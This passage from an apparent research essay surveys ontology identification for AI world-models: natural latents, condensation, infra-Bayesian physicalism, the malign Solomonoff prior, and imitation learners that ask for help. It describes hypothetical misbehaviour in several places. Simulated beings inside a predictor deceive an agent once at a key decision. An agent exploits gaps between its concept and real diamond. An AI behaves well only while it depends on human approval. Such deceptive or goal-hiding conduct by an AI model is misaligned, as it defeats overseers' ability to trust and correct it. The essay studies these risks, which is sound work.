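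People can keep their concepts when their theory of physics changes, which supports this objection. Chemists could still identify carbon after they learned about nuclei. De Blanc, too, suggests studying how people do this. If a program could learn concepts the same way, its designers would not need a fixed ontology or tables like those for the corridor.

The best reply comes from Christiano's later work with Cotra and Xu. A method that learns from perceptions could learn either "diamond" or "what makes people say diamond", and both concepts survive a change in the agent's theory of physics. An agent that discovers quantum fields can redescribe the stone, the teacher's brain and the button in terms of fields, so it will carry over whichever concept it learned, even if that was the wrong one.

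The objection does show that the difficulty need not begin with new physics or a hand-written definition, because the choice between the two concepts can arise with a single model that never changes, as it does in the vault example. By 2021, Christiano considered ontology identification the most obvious core difficulty for one of his own approaches, in which people would learn what a powerful AI knows and use that knowledge themselves. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that eliciting latent knowledge is solvable in the worst case.

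## Are the objects what all good hypotheses have in common?

Chemists kept the concept of carbon when they learned about nuclei, so the old and new theories must both contain the information that the word refers to. Something similar may be true of the hypotheses in brute-force induction. If thousands of programs with different inner workings all correctly predict what happens in a room, the information they all need is a better candidate for an object than a pattern on a single tape. We would then look for objects by comparing hypotheses instead of examining a single one.

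In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. That would be impossible if every way of dividing up the world were a candidate for a word's meaning, so babies must find most of the likely candidates before they hear the word. Wentworth and Lorell ask what would guarantee that two agents with different models find the same candidates.

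### Two conditions for a shared concept

A *latent variable* is a quantity that nobody observes directly but that accounts for patterns among observed ones. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of two observed quantities, X₁ and X₂. Their models give the same probabilities for everything that X₁ and X₂ might be, but may use completely different latent variables. Alice wants a guarantee that she could work out her latent variable, Λ, from Bob's, whichever one he uses. Two conditions matter:

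- **Mediation:** for someone who knows Λ, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable *natural* if it meets both conditions. One example is the temperature of a gas at thermal equilibrium. Either of two well-separated portions of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one portion give almost no information about those in the other.

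The main theorem says that if Bob's latent variable satisfies mediation and Alice's satisfies redundancy, then Bob's determines Alice's. This is because anything that both X₁ and X₂ reveal is information they share, and all the information they share passes through Bob's variable.

If Alice's latent variable also satisfies mediation, redundancy is the weakest condition that gives her the guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once X₁ is known, it provides no further information about X₂. For the guarantee to hold, Alice must then be able to work out Λ from X₁ alone. Bob could use X₂ instead, so she must also be able to work out Λ from X₂ alone.

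Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this:

H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

The left side is the average number of bits you would still need to determine Alice's latent variable if you knew Bob's. The term ε_med measures how far Bob's latent variable is from making X₁ and X₂ independent, and ε_red is the number of bits you would still need to determine Alice's after seeing only X₁ or only X₂.

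Suppose a bag contains two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it twenty times. Let X₁ be the first ten flips, X₂ the last ten, and Λ the identity of the coin. Mediation holds exactly, because the batches are independent once we know the coin. Ten flips are nearly always enough to identify the coin, leaving only 0.0027 bits of uncertainty on average. Suppose Bob explains the same flips by a magnet under the table instead of a biased coin. If his model makes the same predictions and the magnet's setting accounts for everything the two batches share, then knowing that setting leaves at most 0.0054 bits of uncertainty about which coin was drawn.

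The guarantee depends on how we divide the data. If X₁ and X₂ were single flips, each would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the coin. The bound would then be 0.94 bits, which is almost useless because there was only one bit to learn.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The second batch usually shows which side had the majority in the first, leaving 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, mostly from coins that are nearly fair. Any latent variable that makes the batches independent, such as the bias, therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits. The majority is not a natural latent variable, because two batches with 900 heads each have more in common than a majority of heads. But the main theorem requires only that Alice's latent variable be redundant. "There is a diamond here" would not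 need to explain everything that two parts of a scene share, as long as each part revealed the diamond.

### The same theorem for programs

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* restates the result for shortest programs. In its example, a customer and a bartender both learn about the world by Solomonoff induction. The customer points to an unfamiliar drink and orders "one of those", and the bartender brings what the customer expected. They have exchanged far too little data to teach each other their categories, so their agreement needs another explanation.

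We can represent each drink in the bar as a string of bits, and split the string's description into a part Λ, which is the same for all the drinks, and a remainder for that drink. Mediation now means that Λ and all the remainders together are almost as short as the shortest description of the whole collection, so anything relevant to more than one drink must be in Λ, where it is stored only once. Redundancy means that Λ and any one drink's remainder are together almost as short as the shortest description of that drink alone, so everything in Λ is needed to describe each drink.

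If the customer and the bartender each find a Λ that meets both conditions, a short program turns either one into the other. Its length depends on how closely the two Λs meet the conditions and on the logarithm of the complexity of the data. The version for probabilities is weaker because it guarantees only that a translation exists, not that it is short.

The theorem assumes that both parties use the same universal machine and have already divided the world into the same individual drinks. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* calls the second assumption "our most egregious simplification". The bits from a webcam are not already divided into objects. Even a well-divided set of strings may have no natural latent variable.

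### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

The guarantee required Alice and Bob to agree exactly about the observed quantities. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that it can fail badly when they don't. In its example, a channel takes in a million random bits and outputs a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 2^(−50).

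Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the usual measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence. But Alice's natural latent variable is the whole million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he thinks the input and output share no information. Both variables meet the two conditions almost perfectly.

Changing the universal machine in brute-force induction has the same kind of effect. If an interpreter between two machines takes c bits, their mixtures can differ by up to c bits on this measure, and 50 bits would be a very short interpreter. The invariance theorem therefore doesn't ensure that agents with different machines will find the same natural latent variables.

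One partial repair is to construct the latent variable in a standard way, by redrawing each part of the data at random from its distribution given the other parts. In the channel example, the two latent variables still differ by about a million bits, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what any given value would imply about the data. There is also a general bound, though it weakens as the number of parts grows. A second partial repair applies to mixtures of hypotheses. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) proves that a latent variable that stays natural when the weights in a mixture change is also natural for each distribution in the mixture. One could therefore look for latent variables that stay natural however the weights on the surviving programs change.

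### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) is also about when two agents must end up with the same latent variables, but it allows many variables at once. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory by imagining an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

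Suppose the list has two questions, one about fluid mechanics and one about population dynamics. Both answers need the same 50 pages on differential equations. The first needs another 30 pages and the second another 20.

| Filing system | Pages fetched for fluids | Pages fetched for populations | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One book with everything | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Two self-contained books | 80 | 70 | 150 |
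| A shared notebook and two special ones | 80 | 70 | 100 |

Only the last system has the lowest number in every column. Ordinary compression would not favour it over the single book, because both contain 100 pages in total.

In the mathematical version, latent variables replace the notebooks and entropy replaces the page count. A condensation is *perfect* if, for every set of questions, the latent variables that the clerk would fetch contain exactly as much information as the answers. Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations of the same answers correspond. If we group a latent variable with all those whose tags include all of its tags, this group and the matching group in the other condensation determine each other. In an imperfect condensation, some information may end up in neighbouring latent variables, but a more general theorem limits how much is missing from a slightly larger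 group.

Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents*, prove that agreement between natural latent variables is a special case of this. Condensation adds structure on several levels. In their example, 36 points on a plane form four clusters, which in turn form two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones is efficient for the whole set, but answering a question about one late point requires fetching nearly everything. A model with separate latent variables for the groups, the clusters and the scatter of each point does well on most subsets, though not perfectly, because one point doesn't show exactly where its cluster's centre is.

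Demski warns that perfect condensation is sometimes impossible, even approximately. For example, suppose two switches are set at random and a lamp is on only when they differ. Any two of these three facts are unrelated, so they have no common information to put in a shared notebook. Three separate notebooks then hold 3 bits, even though any two of the facts determine the third. No filing system for these facts gives the lowest score for every set of questions.

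The version for programs has an extra difficulty, which *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* illustrates with a random string in which 70% of the bits are ones. A thousand such bits can be compressed to about 881 bits, but storing each one in its own notebook takes at least 1,000. Storing the bits in groups saves space, but looking up a single bit then requires fetching its whole group.

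Even good condensations may not match one to one. In *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), Eisenstat considers someone who steps left or right at random every minute. One filing system records the person's position at the halfway point, then at the quarter points, and so on. Another starts with a point slightly before halfway. The two systems may have no entries in common, but a few entries from either one are enough to estimate an entry in the other fairly well. Eisenstat also suspects that the colours in a visual scene often won't allow the strongest kind of correspondence. For instance, a tree and one of its branches may be too close in scale for their latent variables to separate cleanly. If so, it could be harder to find a diamond in the hypotheses of an agent with a webcam.

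### Maps with several levels

Arbital's older aim was a multi-level map that would let an agent reason about a wing without tracking its atoms. The two conditions for natural latent variables suggest filling the upper levels with variables that can be estimated from each of many separate lower-level parts, and that leave those parts nearly independent once the variable is known. In a gas, the temperature would go above the molecules. If physicists later replaced the molecules with something more fundamental, the temperature could stay where it was, provided the new theory made the same predictions about separate portions of the gas and explained what they have in common. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use these conditions to check whether their concepts will survive in theories nobody has thought of yet.

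*Research Agenda* (2025) proposes building such a map automatically, as a *standalone world-model* without an agent. Reading the model should be like working through a vast codebase and a textbook of new physics. The plan is to compress a large and varied collection of data as far as possible, measuring the length of the compressed version in a language people already know, such as Python. In the best compression, each level would store a single copy of whatever the parts below it share.

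If Python is poorly suited to describing the universe, the compressor would first define a better language. The agenda argues that the shortest definition would proceed in small steps, each simple given the ones before, so people could trace the new language back to Python. The compressor would not define the language with a neural network, because writing out every parameter would take too many bits.

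The information desk example shows a gap in this argument. A single tangled book can be as short as three well-organised notebooks, so compression alone gives no reason to prefer the notebooks. The agenda predicts some "code-golfing", which means shortening programs with unreadable tricks, and expresses the hope that practical adjustments will deal with it. Scoring the amount of text fetched for each question, as condensation does, would address the problem more directly wherever a good condensation exists.

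The agenda divides the work into three problems:

1. Given variables that together form some larger thing, find the abstraction that describes it.
2. Recognise the same abstraction when different variables carry it, as when a glider in the Game of Life moves onto new cells.
3. Sort raw data into sets on which the first two steps can work.

These depend on each other. Learning an abstraction takes many examples of it, but finding those examples takes some knowledge of the abstraction. When the agenda appeared, the third problem had no solid theory.

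In the discussion below the agenda, a researcher objected that it seems to require a revolution in *program induction*, the field of inferring programs from data, or even a complete solution to its problems. The reply was that a problem's difficulty depends on the tools available, and that before cars, travelling at 120 km/h might have looked like a problem in horse breeding. The researcher answered that program induction already uses neural networks and hierarchical representations, and asked whether work on natural abstractions had produced any practical algorithms.

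This seems right as an objection to a plan for the next few years, since the analogy with cars shows only that a new route sometimes exists. With unlimited computing power, it would not matter how much computation the search took. But someone would still have to define exactly what counts as the same abstraction in different variables, and the agenda did not yet contain such a definition.

### Sharing the wrong thing, or nothing

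The guarantee for Alice and Bob applies only to parts of the world that both models identify, and when the models are arbitrary programs, those parts are only the percepts. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are the left and right halves of the camera's picture. Redundancy means that either half reveals the latent variable, so the variable might be "the picture shows a diamond". A photograph of a diamond taped over the lens would give that variable the same value as a real diamond.

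The theorem's translation is also less helpful than it sounds. To find Alice's latent variable from Bob's, one can use Bob's model to predict the left half of the picture, then read her variable from that half. This works for an opaque program, but only because it uses the predicted percept and ignores the tape.

Two distant regions inside the stone would be a better choice of parts. The arrangement of the atoms can be worked out from either region, and given that arrangement, the small vibrations in one region are of little help in predicting those in the other. The crystal structure is thus a plausible natural latent variable. But using it would first require finding those two regions on the tape of every program, which is the original problem again.

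Small errors matter here too. Suppose "a diamond is there" and "the picture shows a diamond" differ in one frame out of a million. Someone who knows whether the picture shows a diamond is missing at most about 0.00002 bits about whether a diamond is there. That is far less than the 0.0054 bits allowed in the coin example, so a guarantee that loose doesn't distinguish the two concepts. But an agent that maximises one of them has a reason to seek out the rare cases where they differ.

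Other objects affect the percepts too little for all good hypotheses to share them. If a ring appears in only one frame of a long video and affects nothing else, it cannot be inferred from the other frames, so it fails the redundancy condition. Condensation would put it in a notebook with a single tag. The marbles in the sealed box affect no percepts at all, so good hypotheses can differ about them no matter how much data arrives.

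Hypotheses may share the concept of diamond even if they disagree about how much diamond there is. In the bar example, Λ is a recipe for a kind of drink and doesn't specify the number of glasses. Programs that have had to describe many diamonds might likewise share a recipe for diamond. Programmers could then look for more diamonds in each program's unobserved regions, but they would need a way to recognise a diamond in an unfamiliar encoding.

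### Goals about which computations run

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel let each hypothesis have its own set of physical states, such as arrangements of atoms or of quantum fields. But all the hypotheses refer to the same list of programs, and each is a joint belief about the outputs of those programs and the state of the physical world. Kosoy and Appel then define goals in terms of which computations the universe runs.

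To identify these, they introduce a mathematical operation called the *bridge transform*. Roughly, a universe runs a program to the extent that the universe's physical state depends on the program's output. Suppose a lamp has a 90% chance of being on if a program outputs 1, and a 20% chance if it outputs 0. These distributions overlap by 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", a total of 0.3. Within the overlap, the physical world would look the same whatever the output, so the probability that the program is not running is at most 0.3. If the lamp were always on for 1 and always off for 0, the universe would certainly be running the program.

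For this to work, the agent must be uncertain about the program's output, since a hypothesis that assumes a fact about programs makes that fact part of every physical state. The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory represents this uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and the agent judges each plan by the distribution under which it does worst.

To define a diamond maximiser, programmers would choose a theory in which diamond has a clear meaning, such as non-relativistic quantum mechanics, and write a program to calculate how matter changes over time. A history containing diamonds counts as real if the universe runs the computation of it. A hypothesis about quantum fields would therefore not need a table that translates fields into carbon atoms. Kosoy and Appel give the details for an agent that wants gliders in the Game of Life. They leave open how to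 treat physical theories that involve chance.

The approach also does without bridging laws. Instead, the agent locates itself by working out where the universe runs the agent's code. In AIXI, a hypothesis needs few extra bits to include an exception where physics changes when every pixel goes black, because "all black" is a short description of a percept. For a physicalist agent, describing the same exception means picking out a particular camera among all the matter in the universe. That takes many more bits, so the agent has little reason to expect new laws of physics when a towel covers the lens.

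However, a goal about computations may not be quite what we wanted, because it seems to make a sufficiently detailed simulation of diamond as good as diamond. This would have helped AIXI-atomic, whose best hypothesis put all the real diamonds inside a giant computer. But an agent with this goal might fill the universe with computers that simulate diamonds.

Another difficulty is that the bridge transform can show that a computation is running but never that it isn't, because finer details of the physical world might depend on it. Goals must therefore obey a *monotonicity principle*, under which running more computations never makes things worse. This is no problem for a diamond maximiser, for which extra diamond is never bad. But a selfish agent has to treat its own death as the worst possible outcome, and an agent that cares about people can't prefer an empty world to one full of misery.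 A later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* called this the strongest objection and reported little progress on the theory's open problems in the intervening year.

One of those problems is finding a suitable simplicity prior for physicalist hypotheses. Brute-force induction gets its prior from the lengths of programs that output percepts, whereas a physicalist hypothesis must relate a whole physical world to the outputs of many programs. Until someone defines that prior, the theory provides a way to state the diamond goal but no brute-force procedure for pursuing it.

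## Could a winning program contain reasoners of its own?

An opaque program can accurately model the room in front of the camera. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that the programs with the most weight might instead simulate other universes, whose inhabitants choose the predictions to serve their own goals. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument at length. A prior is "malign" in this sense if such beings can use it to steer the decisions of whoever relies on it.

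Xu starts with an imaginary programming language that requires every letter of code to appear ten times in a row. Text inside quotation marks is exempt, and one command runs such text as ordinary Python. The shortest way to write almost any program is therefore to spell out that command and put the rest in quotation marks. Programs written this way would bypass any safety the spelling rule might have provided.

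A short program could take a similar detour through another universe:

1. The program simulates a universe with simple laws for a very long time. The simplicity prior does not penalise running time.
2. Intelligent life evolves there and spreads.
3. These beings discover that their laws are simple, so predictors elsewhere that use the simplicity prior will give weight to programs that simulate them.
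4. They guess which part of their universe such a program would copy to its output, such as one cell of a grid at regular intervals, and take control of it.
5. They work out what some distant agent is observing and write the same bits there, so the program passes every test.
6. When the agent faces a decision they care about, they write something else.

Xu suggests that the decision might be about which computer program to run next. The beings could make their output predict a huge reward for running a program that contains copies of them. The argument requires only one simple universe whose inhabitants behave this way.

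### Counting the bits

Suppose a program that models our universe directly needs L bits to specify the universe's laws and starting state, and R bits to locate the agent's sensor in it. The beings' program needs A bits to specify their universe and the rule for reading its output. If only some civilisations would try this, it needs B more bits to account for that. A chance of 1 in 1,000, for example, adds about 10 bits.

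Xu estimates A from the Game of Life. Its rules take 6 bytes in the most convenient language Xu found and 96 in another. Adding 8 bytes for a starting pattern and 2 for the output rule to the 6-byte figure gives 16 bytes, or 128 bits, and Xu considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. But nobody knows whether a pattern that small can lead to intelligent life. Xu uses the 6-byte figure because the beings can concentrate on predictors whose universal machine suits them, but a particular agent's machine may not suit them.

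The beings must also pick our agent out of all those they could imitate. If they chose universes and sensors at random, with simpler ones more likely, this would cost the same L + R bits that the honest program pays. They can do better by ignoring most of the candidates. A sensor could be inside a star or a dust cloud, where nobody is making decisions. If a fraction f of the candidates, by weight, feed a predictor that someone uses for an important decision, ignoring the rest saves G = log2(1/f) bits. The beings' program is then shorter if

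A + B + (L + R − G) < L + R

which simplifies to A + B < G. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Cost in bits | Honest program | Beings' program, G = 200 | Beings' program, G = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Our laws and starting state | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| Finding our sensor | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| The other universe's laws and starting state | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Rules for its input and output | 0 | 40 | 40 |
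| Chance that the beings try this | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Picking our data to imitate | 0 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Total | 1,200 | 1,250 | 1,150 |

With G at 200, the honest program has 2^50 times the weight of the beings' program. With G at 300, the ratio is reversed.

All of these terms are guesses, and G could decide the comparison. Xu supposes that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the beings, and that one decision in a thousand is important. Those figures put G at only about 30 to 40 bits, well below 128. Xu also says that the agent's situation contains at least a million bytes of raw information, but G can't be that large. Our own sensor is among the remaining candidates, so G cannot exceed L + R.

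This saving helped change the mind of Wyeth, a former sceptic. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth describes having assumed that if the universal prior gives substantial weight to a simulation, so should we. But the prior assigns low probability to its user being a computer inside the universe it predicts, and positing beings who care only about decision-makers explains that position in few bits.

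Wyeth also quotes a version by Wei Dai in which both universes have the same laws and the beings run a trillion simulations of our world. The number of copies may matter little, because picking out one copy takes about 40 extra bits, which cancels the trillionfold increase.

The choice of universal machine could also decide the comparison. A might be 128 bits on one machine and 10,000 on another. Neth's objection that nothing singles out the right machine applies here too. Xu suggests basing the choice on a very precise detail of history, so that the beings would have to simulate that history to know which machine was chosen.

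A program without beings could achieve the same saving by searching simulated universes for important predictors and copying their inputs. If its search takes fewer than A + B bits to describe, this program outweighs the beings' program, and it contains no beings with a reason to deviate. Wyeth accepts that pointing directly to our predictor would be simpler if the program had to spell out what intelligence is instead of letting it evolve.

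### Why the algorithm cannot tell in time

While both programs predict the same percepts, the ratio of their weights stays fixed, and the algorithm has no other test.

The program that alternated for six bits and then printed ones needed extra code to specify its switching point. Xu argues that the beings' program doesn't mention a switch, because its code contains the laws of their universe and the deviation follows from what they want. Wyeth adds that a full description still has to identify the moment when they act. Only a few moments have short descriptions, and these become rarer as time passes, so the agent should gradually learn that nobody is going to interfere. But Wyeth thinks this could take many years.

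An analyst who could read the tape might look for a civilisation on it, but this seems no easier than looking for a diamond. Finding one would not be enough, because a faithful simulation of Earth also contains people. The analyst would still have to work out whether the simulated people control the output.

In a review published with Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy attributes the problem to hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own percepts. Such hypotheses need a bridging law to connect the world they describe to those percepts, and the beings win by making that law simpler to specify. Infra-Bayesian physicalism has no bridging laws, so Kosoy expects the beings to lose their enormous advantage there. Christiano agreed that this removes one of their advantages but did not think it solved the problem.

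### Penalising slow programs

Under Levin's measure, each doubling of the running time adds one bit to a program's complexity. A program that runs for 10^60 steps gets a penalty of about 200 bits, enough to reverse either comparison in the table if the penalty applied to only one program. But a direct simulation of our universe also takes a very long time. The penalty favours the direct simulation only if the other universe takes longer to simulate, which is plausible, since its inhabitants have to evolve, learn their physics and then work out what is happening in ours.

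A fixed limit on running time, as in the bounded mixture agent, is stricter. One reader of Wyeth's essay pointed out that such a limit would usually exclude programs that simulate our universe as well. The winner would then be some faster program, perhaps a better method of induction with its own prior. Another reader saw no problem with this, as long as the program predicted well. That is reasonable if only the average error matters, but the winning program would still be opaque.

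Selecting for speed may not keep such a program free of goals either. Xu cites an argument by Evan Hubinger that the fastest program overall may search for a predictor and then run it. Searching for a faster predictor can take more time than it saves, so the search may end with a predictor that does unnecessary computation, some of which could serve the predictor's own goals.

### Can the beings know whom they are predicting?

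The inhabitants of the simulated universe have no way to see which part of it the program copies to its output. A simple rule might start reading a cell long before anyone exists to control it, or read it too often for any machine to keep up. Xu replies that a late starting time can have a short description, and that the inhabitants could prepare a message first and then send it quickly over many channels at once. Christiano adds that the honest program has a similar problem, because a rule for reading one person's typing from a certain date onwards is not simple.

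A harder problem, raised by the blogger nostalgebraist (2024) in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, is that the exact prior is uncomputable, so no being inside a Turing machine can run it or simulate anyone who does. Such beings can study only computable substitutes. People who choose a substitute for practical use will want quick answers, so they will probably choose one that gives little weight to slow simulated universes.

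If the beings simulate an agent that considers their universe as a hypothesis, the simulation is also circular, because it has to include a slower copy of the beings. By the time the simulation reaches the moment when the agent reads their output, that moment has already passed for the beings.

A defender of the argument replied that the beings could reason about the agent without simulating it, just as an expert on a panel of ten can guess which kinds of advice a government will trust without simulating the government and the other nine experts. nostalgebraist warned that a small approximation can change the whole answer. For example, ignoring the thin layer of air next to an aeroplane's wing gives the wrong forces, however thin the layer is. Several people in the discussion wanted a formal model to settle which analogy fits, but nobody had one.

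A computer could in principle run the bounded mixture agent, so uncomputability is not an obstacle. But no hypothesis has enough time to simulate the whole agent, so beings inside a hypothesis would have to rely on shortcuts.

Wyeth lists several more conditions. The reasoners must evolve fairly soon, have a great deal of computing power, care about influencing other universes, and perhaps coordinate with rival civilisations. If the rivals want different things, their efforts might cancel out. Xu answers that one simple universe may dominate, since each extra bit halves a program's weight, or that a hundred equal rivals could each have a 1% chance of acting. Wyeth guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, although the argument has no obvious logical flaw.

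### One error within the guarantee

In another review of Xu's essay, John Wentworth argues that with enough data the mixture does as well as the best program in any computable world, so beings who keep deviating lose their influence. This loss bound seems to protect the agent, but Wentworth grants that it fails if the world depends on the predictor's own output, as it does for AIXI.

Even where the guarantee holds, the beings may need to deviate only once. In the last column of the table, their program outweighs the honest one by a factor of 2^50. If it assigns probability 1 to the wrong bit, the mixture loses about 50 bits and the program loses all its weight. The bound allows a total loss of 1,200 bits, enough for 24 such errors from different programs. The bound measures only how improbable the observed bits were under the mixture, not the damage that follows an error, and a single error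 could lead the agent to hand its factories over to the beings.

An error about an action the agent doesn't take doesn't count against the program that made it. Suppose the beings' program falsely predicts that a diamond press will explode. The agent doesn't build the press, so no percept ever contradicts the prediction.

Christiano replied to Wentworth that the danger remains if some important decisions give no feedback and the beings can recognise them. Wentworth answered that the agent needs training data for every class of decision the beings could recognise. But the designers would have to identify those classes in advance, because if the first mistake is catastrophic, it is too late to collect the data afterwards.

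### Probabilities and stakes

Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, holds that simplicity is not essential to the argument. Matolcsi imagines asking an honest AI which choice humanity's president will approve of ten years later, going to war with aliens or giving in to them. The AI reasons that simulations of such moments outnumber real ones, and that the simulations' creators probably have values closer to the aliens'. It therefore predicts that the president will approve of giving in.

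Matolcsi thinks the biggest mistake was asking for a probability without considering the stakes. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 such moments are simulations in which the decision affects one planet, and in the real one it affects a million. The real case should then count for about a thousand times as much as all the simulations together.

A brute-force agent can't follow this advice. Its planning formula uses the rewards that programs output, and a reward of 1 counts the same whether the program simulates our universe or another one. To weigh the stakes, the agent would have to find out what its action affects under each hypothesis, which requires an inspectable world-model.

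### Asking when hypotheses disagree

An agent can also ask for help when its leading hypotheses disagree, which it can detect from their outputs alone. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies this to an agent that learns to imitate a human demonstrator. The agent's hypotheses are models of the demonstrator. A model counts as leading if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it, where α is a small number the designers choose.

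The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it. Suppose one model assigns 90% to the left lever and 10% to the right, while another assigns 20% and 80%. The agent pulls left 20% of the time, pulls right 10% of the time, and asks the demonstrator the other 70%. As long as the true model is among the leading ones, the agent never chooses an action by itself more often than the demonstrator would.

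Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the true model stays among the leading models forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. They also prove that requests for help become rare, and that events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely. In their toy example, the agent has about half a million models of someone who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it averaged about 487 requests for help per run, and no client left.

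The method works with opaque models, but it can require very many questions. α has to be well below w, and the bound on the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/(α³w). If w is 2^(−1,200), the bound exceeds 2^4,800. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest letting the agent watch the demonstrator first, so that wrong models lose weight. But beings who imitate the demonstrator perfectly would keep any advantage in weight they had over the true model. If their programs together outweigh the true model by a factor of 2^50, as many as 2^50 of them could each have as much weight as the true model, and each could force a question at a different time.

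A comment below Xu's essay puts the practical limit much lower, at about 30 bits. Beyond that, the malign programs hold more than 99.9999999% of the weight. The theorems also assume that the true model is on the list. The agent only imitates its demonstrator, so it would make diamond no better than a person could.

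## Does the argument hold for learners that can be run?

Nobody will ever build a computer that tests every program up to some useful length. In 2015, several readers objected in comments on the online copy of MIRI's essay that a learner with limited time and memory has to model the world differently, so the trouble with diamonds might disappear if we don't assume unlimited computing power. Soares answered some of them there.

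### Would limited computing power remove the problem?

One reader, Jacob Cannell, argued that assuming unlimited computing power can make the right algorithm harder to find. He said an agent with that much power would follow its world-model far into the future, where the possibilities multiply, and its programmers would have to define a goal over all of them. Children, by contrast, start with a small model and simple drives, which develop together. Cannell compared this to simulating an infinite universe, where assuming a huge computer is a distraction because the right method, as in some games, takes the same amount of work whatever the size of the world.

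Soares replied that anyone with too much computing power can just not use it. This is correct, because any program that runs on a small computer also runs on a large one. If a limited agent could pursue the diamond goal, a computer the size of Jupiter could too. Soares had claimed that nobody knew such a program for any hardware, and limiting the hardware doesn't change that. But the reply is no reason to think that people who start from the unlimited case will find the program sooner, which is what Cannell doubted.

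Another reader took this argument further. AIXI can replace all its high-level descriptions with one model of basic particles, so it seems natural to ask what happens to its concept of carbon if that model doesn't include carbon. A limited agent has no single true model. It doesn't have time to work out how a bridge behaves from its atoms, so it keeps separate models of bridges, chemicals and particles, and uses a more detailed one only where the precision is worth the time. If it discovers quarks, it can still keep the concept of carbon in its model of chemicals.

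That would be an advantage, but the same reader then asked how we could ensure that the right arrangements of particles in a limited agent's detailed model correspond to "carbon" in its coarser one, and that the agent's goal keeps using that concept. This is the ontology identification problem again, except that both models are now inside the agent at the same time. The programmers would also have to find the concept of carbon in the first place, and limiting the agent's memory doesn't show them where it is.

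Machines with limited computing power may not divide the world into levels that people recognise. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses N. Lawrence's argument that people are forced to form compact models and layers of abstraction because they can process far more information than they can take in or pass on. A machine that exchanges data at enormous speed is under less pressure to do so, and its abstractions may be finer than ours or just different.

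Cannell also thought that we would learn more from experiments than from theory. One proposal was to raise populations of child-like AIs in simulated worlds, without telling them that the worlds are simulated, and to develop the safest designs further. Another reader replied with the example of an AI that wants stamps. While it can only buy them, it behaves like any other collector. With more ability, it might steal money for stamps or get its own printing press. Many different goals produce the same behaviour when an AI has few options, so tests on the weak version can't distinguish between those goals. An AI that knows it depends on people's approval also has a reason to behave well, whatever its goal.

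Soares's best argument for theory was historical. The expert systems of the 1970s combined databases of logical sentences with many improvised rules, and their builders could have concluded that nothing neater was possible. Then Judea Pearl and others worked out how to represent probabilities and causes in networks, which replaced a class of improvised solutions. Cannell replied that these networks took over only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were now replacing most of the rest.

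The next decade supported Cannell's view of where progress would come from. But Soares had also imagined asking a programmer from the future how a machine builds a multi-level model of the world, and expected a clear explanation. Cannell expected that programmer to have "pretty detailed knowledge of what the circuits are doing". In 2026, engineers can't give such an account of their largest networks, and Genewein and colleagues still list the reliable emergence of robust world-models as a research direction. So people have built very capable systems without first understanding how those systems represent things. The networks may still contain such representations, and researchers can look for them because the networks can be run.

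### A readable model without objects

In 2011, Joel Veness, Hutter and colleagues published a working approximation of AIXI. It replaces the list of all programs with a much more limited set of hypotheses called *context trees*, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. To use a tree, start at the root and follow the branch for the latest bit, then the branch for the bit before it, and so on until you reach a leaf. The leaf records which bits have followed that context in the past. If it has counted a zeros and b ones, it predicts a 1 with probability

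(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1)

Suppose the data are 01010101, and the bit before them was a 1. The smallest tree uses no context. Its counts are four zeros and four ones, so it gives the next bit an even chance of being 0 or 1. A tree that looks one bit back has two leaves, one for each value of the previous bit. The leaf for a previous bit of 1 has counts of four zeros and no ones, so it predicts a 0 with probability 4.5/5, or 90%. If the two trees start with equal weight, the second now has 70 times the weight of the first, because it gave the data 70 times the probability. The weighted average of their predictions gives a 0 a probability of about 89%.

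There are 458,330 trees that use at most the last five bits, and each further bit roughly squares the number. *Context-tree weighting* can still compute the exact weighted average over all of them because the trees share branches, and its work per bit grows only in proportion to the depth. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues point out in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) that the method is the best possible predictor for data generated by random trees of this kind, but is not universal over all programs.

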